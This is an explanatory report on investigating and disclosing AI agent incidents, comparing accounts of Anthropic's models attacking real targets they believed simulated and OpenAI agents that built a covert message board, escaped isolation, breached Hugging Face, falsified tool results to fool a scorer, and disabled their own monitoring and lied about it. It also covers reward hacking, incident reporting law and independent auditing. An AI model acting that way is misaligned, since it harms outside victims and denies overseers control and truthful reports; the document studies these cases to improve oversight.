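More than half of the effect disappeared within three turns, and the run lasted 1,881 actions. A warning in the opening instructions might therefore have done little by the time it mattered, although Anthropic did not test that directly.

Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. Without changes, it engaged with the real company's site in about 69% of continuations. A registration record showing an established business barely changed the rate (67%). A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and most of that was harmless page reading. A firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. These percentages are consistent with 48 continuations per version, in which case the true rate behind the zero could be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three.

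The internal research model had seemed the most reassuring in the original transcript because it stopped its attack as soon as it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed that moment for up to ten actions at a time, the model backed off in only 5.5% of continuations. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would typically continue for about 120 more. If the chances are not independent, some runs might never stop. A transcript records only one of the many ways a run could have gone, and the original recorded an unlikely, favourable one.

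Re-runs also have weaknesses. Each one includes all the bad behaviour that came before the chosen step, which may push the model to continue it. In longer continuations, another Claude model made up the tool results. Other models graded most of the outputs, and Anthropic could not check all of their labels by hand. Anthropic trusts comparisons between versions more than any single percentage.

Rebuilding the whole situation from the start avoids the inherited behaviour but creates a worse problem, because the model may notice that the situation is simulated. In 150 simulated runs of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

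### Looking at internal activations

The last method is to examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic used one tool that translates activations into short written descriptions and another that measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a given word.

In the Mythos 5 run, the model described its surroundings as simulated in the reasoning accompanying 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the first tool produced a statement that something was real. The second tool found traces of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, slightly more than the 8.2% in comparable text. Both results may reflect doubts that the model did not write down.

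These results are only hints, because the first tool can invent things. The tool also described some of the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing", but that description would fit any written argument for continuing, whether or not the model was sincere. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own.

| Method | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
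|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the run | Called the internet simulated throughout | Tested the question and got it wrong | Called the target real |
| Follow-up questions | Inconsistent answers, more candid in "private" | Admitted at least some bias every time | Conceded that it lacked permission |
| Re-runs | Signs of a real network changed its words more than its actions | Usually continued where the original had stopped | Stopped when told it lacked permission |
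| Internal activations | Weak signs of unstated doubt | Weak signs of rationalising in 10 of 210 answers | No result given |
| Main fault | Biased reasoning and recklessness | Biased reasoning, with some concern for real victims | Recklessness about permission |

Anthropic writes that it trusts the reasoning traces and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. That ranking is surprising because the same report corrects an error caused by trusting reasoning traces. The re-runs did the most to distinguish the two explanations, since they showed what happened to the behaviour when the supposed reason for it changed.

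Anthropic also searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. A milder form appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late in training, so training did not seem to strengthen it. Even an experienced investigator with every transcript and access to the model can evidently fail to find a system factor.

### Two reports on the Hugging Face intrusion

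On 26 August 2026, OpenAI and METR each published a report on the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. METR's was titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation whose chief scientist was one of the three investigators, published the same report under the same title. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the independent one is 91.

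The outline is the same in both accounts. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but they shared an internal store of software packages. They began using the store as a message board, and they found a way through it to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used leaked credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to enter its systems.

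| | OpenAI's report | METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to July, and the response afterwards | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all transcripts from 7 July onwards |
| Scale | 41 Hugging Face servers ran the agents' code, and agents downloaded four private code repositories | About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Agents' reasoning | Mostly summarised | Many quotations and paraphrases |
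| Missed warnings | Several, from May to July | Outside the agreed scope |
| Causes in training | Examined | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI has the training records, so it is the better source on what Ezell and colleagues call system factors, while METR is the better source on what they call cognitive errors.

### How many agents took part

The number of agents changed how outsiders understood the event. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts METR's figure with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. A single rogue agent would suggest a rare accident, but when hundreds join in, something in their training or situation must make joining likely.

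How likely an agent was to join the attack depends on which agents are counted. About 58% of the agents that used the board took part. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, METR found that over 90% did. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 that took part were at most a few percent of the total. METR's transcripts cover only agents that had contact with the board, so they can't show why most agents never looked for it or never found it.

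Selection also affected an earlier stage of the work. METR's first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion, which would be expected to find intruders. For METR's last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by whether the agent had interacted with the message board. According to Redwood Research, the team then checked for gaps by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

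### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before Hugging Face did.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team observed this, but OpenAI does not say how the team responded |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents using the package store as a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
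| 5 July | After an outage, signs that someone had taken administrator control of the store | OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in the research systems | OpenAI investigated and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

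The failure summary of the outage led engineers to make the wrong repair. It described a compromised server, so they fixed the server. But the agents still had the habit of communicating through it, and within two days of the restart they had built a new message board in the new store.

Responders had identified a message board on 27 June, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or what it meant when they dealt with the outage about a week later. The company had a record of the board, but the people who decided to resume testing were not told about it. Linking the July incident to the June alert might have helped more than additional logging.

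OpenAI discovered its own involvement nine days after an agent first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers, and 69 days after the first message on the original board, on 12 May. OpenAI has since deployed monitoring of reasoning traces, which it believes would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, it built this monitoring with knowledge of the incident.

Outsiders must rely on OpenAI's account for most of this history, because METR could not examine how the company had responded. OpenAI's admissions are more credible than self-praise would be, because it had little to gain from making them.

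### Why the agents attacked

The two reports differ on the agents' goal. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

METR based its version on a detailed reading of messages and reasoning traces. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also examine their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. So they looked for a way to deceive the scorer and hoped to find details about the scorer at Hugging Face.

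The agents were wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. No one could have learned from the server logs or a count of affected machines that the attack resulted from this mistake. If METR is right, changing the answer files would not have removed the agents' motive.

According to METR, the agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the results to be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent called another's uploads malicious and took no part, according to a passage quoted in the comments on the LessWrong posting, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

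The agents wrote openly in these reasoning traces, even about deception. METR notes that they planned to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, possibly because OpenAI tries not to train models on what they write there. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues that supports this idea. When developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it could learn to hide the reasoning and still cheat. An investigator should therefore ask how a model was trained before deciding how far to trust its reasoning trace. A model that is frank about cheating may still have the kind of bias found in Mythos 5, since it can state its reasons openly and still weigh the evidence badly.

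### What made the attack likely

Both reports blame impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one:

> (0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This comparison is strong because it includes the tasks that did not lead agents to the board. It still doesn't prove that impossibility was the cause. Unsolved tasks also kept agents working longer, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to reason.

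According to Redwood Research, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. But models have answered 78% of all the tasks correctly. Either the estimate is too high, or some of those correct answers came from methods the benchmark was not supposed to reward.

Beyond this shared explanation, METR points to the scale of the experiment, in which tens of thousands of agents started together and some ran for days. OpenAI reviewed its training runs and found that the behaviour had been growing there. In one training task, an agent gained access to a program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the main model involved, and so did probing of systems outside the task. Agents' unauthorised messages did not become much more frequent, but they more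 often involved sharing data.

METR could not have found this in the transcripts of the attack, because about 95% of the agents involved ran on that one internal model. A habit shared by nearly every agent is hard to recognize from a single incident.

### When the transcript itself is wrong

The agents developed ways to falsify the results of tool calls so that their runs would look honest to the scorer. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it reviewed. In one small test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed one word, but the transcript shows a different word as the result.

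OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may be compatible, because the transcript accurately recorded what the tool returned, but the agent had arranged for the tool to return something false. A hash chain would not detect this. The earlier steps in which the agent set up the deception remained visible, so an investigator can look for them, or compare the result with a log kept by the machine that ran the command.

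All the falsified calls METR found were obvious tests. It could not rule out subtler ones, and its automated search had missed at least one known case.

Many transcripts were also incomplete. When an agent's working environment crashed and restarted, the most recent part of its transcript could be lost. Redwood Research estimates that the investigators had records of a little over 90% of the relevant activity. The transcripts didn't show when each action happened, so the investigators had to work out the times before they could say who had copied whom.

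Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. The transcripts don't show why, but METR suspects that an outside process killed them. This is one of the few details that a shutdown record would have shown better than the transcripts.

The investigators could not read all this material themselves, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They used free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000, and its agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The team did not catch it lying, but found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Anthropic's offline monitor did the same when it read Mythos 5's reasoning. METR's message counts are probably more reliable than its account of motives, because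 they depend less on a model's interpretation.

### What only the victim's records hold

OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence. Hugging Face could see the intruder's activity on its own systems, and counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hugging Face had called in the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. OpenAI had the agents' messages and reasoning, but had not connected them with the break-in.

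The two companies made the connection by comparing their records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package store in its own records. The shared credentials and the network name were much stronger evidence of a connection than similar timing or methods.

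OpenAI's statements about other victims depend on outside records too. Its agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. OpenAI could establish what its agents did there, but relied on Modal to confirm that the platform itself was not compromised.

The same limit applies to the Anthropic cases. Fifteen outside machines installed the package that Mythos 5 published, and the model treated them in its reasoning as scripted parts of the exercise. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that deliberately test new packages in isolation, but the owners are better placed to confirm this and to check for damage. In the Opus 4.7 run, the transcript includes a request to delete a user's account at the real company. When Anthropic asked about it, the model answered that it had "likely" deleted a real record, which the company's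 own database could confirm.

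## Writing the incident report and opening the evidence to outsiders

Most people who could learn from an incident will never see its transcripts. They get an incident report, usually written by the company involved, and can't learn from anything the writer leaves out, even if it stays in a log for years.

### A poor report and a better one

Both reports below are invented. They concern run 5521, in which the shop's refund agent paid back three orders when the customer had asked about one. A busy manager might write this:

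> On 3 March an AI error caused the refund agent to overpay one customer. The spending limit stopped the agent as designed, and the impact was minimal. We have fixed the problem.

The manager could defend every line. But a reader can't tell how long the mistake went unnoticed, whether it happened to anyone else, or what the shop changed. With the log, the shop could have written this instead:

| Part | Entry |
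|---|---|
| What happened | A customer complained about order 1182. The agent refunded that order and two others, overpaying $145. |
| Timeline | 3 March, 14:02:27: first wrong refund. 14:02:33: the spending limit ends the run, and the system files a shutdown record that nobody reads. 5 March, 10:15: the customer telephones. 6 March, 16:00: an engineer changes the refund tool. |
| Detection delay | 44 hours, from the first wrong refund to the telephone call |
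| Versions | Model M4 (requested and answering), scaffold 2.3, refund policy of 11 January |
| Key passages | Step 3, policy page: refund "all affected orders". Step 4, reasoning trace: "The customer has four orders, so all four are affected." |
| Similar runs searched | All 24,650 stored runs from the past 90 days, for refunds on an order number the customer had not given. The search found 14 and staff read them all. Five were wrong, including this one. The search cannot find a wrong refund on an order the customer did mention. |
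| Harm | Six wrong refunds to five customers, $405 in total, checked against the payment company's records |
| Causes | Loose policy wording: high confidence. In 20 re-runs from step 4, the agent chose extra orders 17 times with the old wording and twice with the new. A refund tool that accepted any order: certain. Whether the model misreads other policies: not tested. |
| Remedy | New wording, and a refund tool that rejects any order number missing from the customer's message. In a replay it rejected all six wrong refunds. It also rejected the refunds in nine correct runs where customers had described the item instead, so staff now handle those. |
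| Withheld | From the public version: customer details, and the size of the spending limit, which would help a fraudster. An auditor can ask for the full transcript until next March. |

The search makes the biggest difference because four of the five bad runs never reached the spending limit and so left no failure summary. Counting them nearly triples the loss. The entry also describes how the search was done and what it could miss, because a large number of searched runs can mislead readers without those details. Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 runs and still missed a break-in.

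Stating how confident you are in a conclusion makes a report easier to correct. Anthropic's July explanation, that its models had mistaken real targets for simulated ones, was based on what the models had written. If the company had stated that basis and listed re-runs as remaining work, withdrawing the explanation in September would have looked like the next step of an investigation.

Quoted passages can also mislead. For example, action 82 of the Claude Mythos 5 run would mislead readers if it were quoted without action 81. If the transcript has a passage that counts against the report's explanation, the writer should quote it.

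The harm entry should name whoever confirmed the harm, since the log seldom can. For the visa applications, that was the State Department.

### The US guidance of October 2026

The NIST, NSA and CISA guidance that defines a control incident sets out ten voluntary practices. US agencies now use the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, so an "SI agent" in the guidance is an agent in the sense used here. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that the guidance is aimed especially at models that are not yet released or that run with reduced safeguards. Companies that only use such agents may apply it too.

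All five stages correspond to something that went wrong at a large developer before the guidance appeared.

| Stage | Practices | A case where this went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; trained and ready staff | Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had an open internet connection |
| Detect | Monitoring; checking and securing the monitors | One setting switched off Anthropic's bioweapon flags on contractor platforms for eleven months |
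| Respond | Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; stopping the activity | OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board in June and let the test continue |
| Recover | Strengthening containment before restarting | OpenAI rebuilt its package store, and agents had a new message board there within two days |
| Report | Telling affected parties, the government and the public | Anthropic told the Philadelphia police 9 or 10 days after it discovered the false tip |

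A control incident requires "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, including implicit ones. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. If the refund agent obeyed a hidden command on a web page and paid a stranger, the guidance would not treat that as primarily a control incident, because an attacker gave the instruction. The shop would have a cybersecurity incident instead. An event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone instructing them to.

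The agencies have also described the term in two ways. The NSA's press release (NSA, 2026) refers to actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent", while the guidance covers actions that "may or may not affect an external party". If an agent disables its own monitor in a sealed test, that is clearly a control incident under the guidance, but someone who had read only the press release might leave it out. A company should use the guidance's wording and record that it does.

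A test run in which the agent had an open route to the internet but never used it would arguably be a near miss, and a company could find such runs only in its network settings and logs. Under the guidance, organisations should set criteria and severity scores for near misses as well as incidents. But it leaves a fuller treatment of severity scores to future work, so one company may rate an event as minor that another would rate as serious.

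**Evidence and root cause.** Collecting evidence is the fifth practice and shutting down the activity is the sixth. That order makes sense when the danger allows it, because an abrupt stop can destroy evidence. In the Hugging Face case, agents whose working environments crashed could lose the latest part of their transcripts. If the agent is doing damage, the company has to stop it first and then copy what remains. None of the ten practices has "root cause" in its title. Finding the cause is part of both analyzing the evidence and the seventh practice, because a company can't tell whether it has strengthened the right part of its containment until it knows what failed.

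The decision to restart also needs someone who knows the history. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance encourages companies to write shutdown policies and calls for executives to take a more personal part in pausing or restarting a project after learning of the relevant risks. At OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know that on-call staff had already found a message board. A shutdown policy also lets auditors look for missing shutdown records, because it sets out in advance which events should produce one.

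The last three practices cover notifying affected parties, the government and the public. The guidance also wants companies to give outsiders a channel for reporting incidents to them. The victim may notice first, as Hugging Face did, and without such a channel may have nobody to tell. NIST's May 2026 workshop separated incident reporting from information sharing, which companies tend to mix up. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority, and information sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Near misses fit more naturally into information sharing, where nobody has to decide whether they meet a legal definition.

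It's still unclear who should report an incident when several companies share one system. In run 5521, the shop wrote the policy, another firm may have supplied the scaffold, and a third ran the model. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection and the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that need more work. Until that work is done, the shop should specify in its contracts who reports.

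### What the law requires

The EU, California and New York each have a law that makes some reports compulsory. The EU's AI Act has two separate duties.

| | EU: most capable general-purpose models | EU: high-risk systems | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Much the same as California |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The national authority where the incident happened | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
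| How fast | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest cases | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| In force | Since August 2025 | In practice from December 2027 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

EU law defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The reporting duty for high-risk systems has little effect yet because the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

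California's SB 53 covers developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury
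- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Under the law, a risk is "catastrophic" only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

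All of these deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident or determines that one has happened, but some leave more time to investigate than others. If the false police tip had been reportable, telling the authorities after 9 or 10 days would have met California's deadline but missed New York's by about a week.

A short deadline makes a company more likely to get the cause wrong at first. Anthropic had found its first three break-ins by 24 July and published an explanation on 30 July that it later withdrew. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, which several large developers have signed, deals with this by splitting the report into a short first notice, updates at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The later reports must include the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any related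 patterns, such as near misses. A company outside the EU could follow the same sequence, reporting the facts and the harm first and the causes later.

### Events below the thresholds

The next table applies these definitions to events from 2026. The answers are interpretations, and a regulator might disagree with some of them. New York's definition largely follows California's, so the table has no separate column for it.

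| Event | Control incident in the US guidance? | Serious incident in the EU? | Critical safety incident in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 5521 (invented) | Doubtful, since the agent misread an instruction | No | No |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Probably | No | No |
| 20 visa applications | Yes | No | No |
| Bioweapon filters switched off | No, since no agent acted | No | No |
| Anthropic's four break-ins | Yes | Arguable | Probably not |
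| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes | Arguable | Arguable |
| OpenAI agents weakening their monitoring | Yes | Probably not | Arguable |

Whether the break-ins and the Hugging Face attack are reportable in the EU is arguable for a similar reason. The voluntary code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition requires one of the listed harms, and these incidents caused no deaths or loss of critical infrastructure. It may also matter whether the company had put the model involved on the EU market, because some of the models were internal research models.

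In California, reporting depends almost entirely on the fourth kind of incident. The Hugging Face agents falsified tool results to deceive what they believed was a scorer. This looks like deception aimed at monitoring, in a test that was not designed to provoke it. The company must decide whether the episode shows a materially higher risk of killing 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. It has a strong incentive to conclude that it does not.

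The last row comes from *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026), which describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause could be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Of the events here, this is perhaps the closest to what California's legislators had in mind, but it injured nobody and damaged nothing outside the company. The log is the only evidence that it happened and the only thing that could settle whether the agent was deceiving anyone.

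Under a strict reading, a year in which agents entered 41 Hugging Face servers could therefore produce no mandatory AI incident reports. The thresholds are high because legislators aimed them at catastrophes, and a regulator would learn little from receiving a report of every mistaken refund. But catastrophes are rare, and a regulator could see a pattern of behavior developing in lesser incidents. Lowering the threshold for confidential reports of control incidents would help more than shortening the deadline for reporting catastrophes.

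Other laws may still apply to an event that falls below the AI thresholds. The GDPR gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the authorities about most leaks of personal data. If the delivery company's agent shows four customers a stranger's address, the company will likely have to consider that deadline long before any requirement in the AI Act.

### What the public collections omit

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely on news reports, so neither can include an event that no journalist has heard about. The database's editors review submitted articles and group them by incident, which lets readers compare different outlets' accounts. The OECD's monitor uses software to find articles, so it has more cases but checks them less. Both totals also depend on how much journalists care about AI, which makes a rise in 2026 hard to interpret. After agents escaped over the summer,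 a news editor may well run a story about a misdirected form that they would once have ignored.

Companies can fill part of this gap by publishing cases that no outsider would have noticed. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. These reports are valuable because OpenAI can draw on transcripts, whereas a journalist would have had to rely on a victim or a leak. However, many readers did not learn of the May and June incidents until the autumn.

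OpenAI chose the 19 cases itself and gave no rate, so they could be a large share of what happened or a tiny one. Johnson reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer. That is a guess about the whole industry and one kind of misbehaviour, so it can't be used to calculate what share of incidents OpenAI's list captured. The list would be more informative if OpenAI added how many runs it had searched, over what period, and what made a case serious enough to include.

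A company's list can also come late for the people most affected. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

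From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, anonymised and combined. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will get a count of very serious events without names, transcripts or the number of runs. If the first count is zero, the narrow definition of a critical safety incident will probably explain that more than the models' behaviour does.

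| Collection | Who selects the cases | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Editors, from submitted articles | Events that nobody reported publicly, and logs |
| OECD monitor | Software, from news articles | The same, with less human checking |
| OpenAI's published cases | OpenAI | The rate, and any cases it did not find or chose not to publish |
| California's yearly summary | Developers, then the state | Company names, individual runs and everything below the threshold |

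### Candour against liability, security and secrets

A company's lawyers will often prefer the three-line report, because a detailed one can help an injured customer sue, a thief find the weak point, or a competitor learn how the system works. Some of these worries justify withholding much more than others.

Security is a good reason to withhold a detail for a while. If other companies still run software with the flaw that an agent exploited, publishing the method could cause more break-ins. That reason no longer applies once they have repaired the flaw, so the report should give a date when the company will reconsider withholding the detail.

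Trade secrets justify less secrecy than companies tend to claim. The shop can explain run 5521 fully without revealing anything a rival would want. Cases are harder when the cause lies in the training, as with the cheating whose growth OpenAI traced through its training runs. Even then, a company can usually say that training rewarded agents for copying answers without publishing how the training worked.

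Liability is the weakest reason to leave facts out, at least where the log survives. A court can order the company to hand over the log, as one ordered OpenAI to do with 20 million conversations, and a vague report will then look like concealment. Lawyers have a better case for caution about fault, because an early sentence that blames the wrong component may cost the company money and mislead readers. That risk is another reason to attach a confidence level to each cause.

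Disclosing an incident also benefits people outside the company, which the company's lawyers will not count. Anthropic began searching its own transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and found break-ins that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Google and Meta also disclosed escapes that summer. Disclosing early embarrassed OpenAI, while much of the benefit went to its competitors and to people whose systems the competitors' models had entered. When disclosure hurts the company that makes it and helps others, companies will probably disclose too little if reporting is voluntary.

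Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, have worked on this problem. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper written partly at GovAI, propose that developers give safety-critical information to governments, other developers and independent experts, with protections for commercial secrets. A company then no longer has to choose between telling everybody and telling nobody. For an incident, the division might look like this:

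| Recipient | What it needs | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Affected organisation | Everything the agent did on its systems, at once | Other victims' details |
| Regulator | The full report, and transcripts on request | Very little, if the regulator keeps it confidential |
| Other developers | How the failure happened and how to search for it | Customer data, and training methods |
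| Public | The report, with a list of what is missing | Personal data, and flaws that others have not yet repaired |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cited earlier, compares reporting systems on seven dimensions, including whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. In American aviation, pilots and controllers have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976, and NASA removes the names before anyone else sees the reports. The agency that licenses them generally can't use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime, so people report mistakes to NASA that they wouldn't volunteer to that agency.

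The aviation model would need changes for AI. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers, so removing a company's name from a report will rarely hide its identity. Readers would have recognized the company in an anonymous report about 1,200 agents sharing a message board. Protecting individual engineers would be easier, and they often know about a near miss before their managers do. No amnesty should let a company delay telling a victim. The police department and the State Department needed to know who had sent them false information, whatever protection Anthropic might have had from a regulator.

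### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider who can read the logs does not have to rely on the company's own report. The new federal guidance encourages developers to work with independent auditors, and the two companies with the most publicised incidents have begun to give some auditors access.

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, some fifteen interviews, and internal data on test results, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic describes six METR staff as having access like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

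OpenAI followed in mid-November with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay would do little harm to a study of model behaviour, but in an incident it could delay the notice a victim needs. The agreement should therefore exempt notices to affected parties.

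Johnson reports complaints that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known research groups, and questions about why the companies don't hire established cybersecurity or incident response firms. Investigations seem to need both kinds of skill. Security firms know how to trace an intruder through a network, but few have re-run a model from action 81 to see whether it would do the same thing. Using more evaluators also reduces the influence of any one. A group that depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if it takes no fee.

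The evaluators have as much material to review as the companies do. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to watch the models they test, because there was so much data. The federal guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone. An auditor with limited time may learn more by testing the company's monitors, for example by planting failures, than by reading a few hundred transcripts that the monitors have already passed.

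### When the evaluator sees more than the public

METR's work at Anthropic shows that an evaluator may be unable to publish much of the evidence it sees. METR was estimating how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Although this was not an incident investigation, similar terms could apply to one.

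Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If a description of faster research methods helped every other developer adopt them, a safety assessment would have sped up what it was meant to monitor. But the redactions also keep readers from weighing the evidence themselves, and a second reader is most useful when the evidence is hard to interpret. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them.

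The published evidence shows how much such choices can matter. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used Anthropic's version of a general index of model abilities and estimated in its main analysis that scores were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Outsiders can dispute these numbers because METR could publish them, but they have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence.

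METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Any evaluator should ask for both rights. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what was redacted.

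An evaluator with access can also compare what a company writes privately with what it tells the public. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version, which METR also read. The central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

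Neither version was false, but the public one gave the estimate without the doubt, much as a failure summary leaves out doubt when it reduces a run to one line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which someone with only the public report would have had little reason to suspect.

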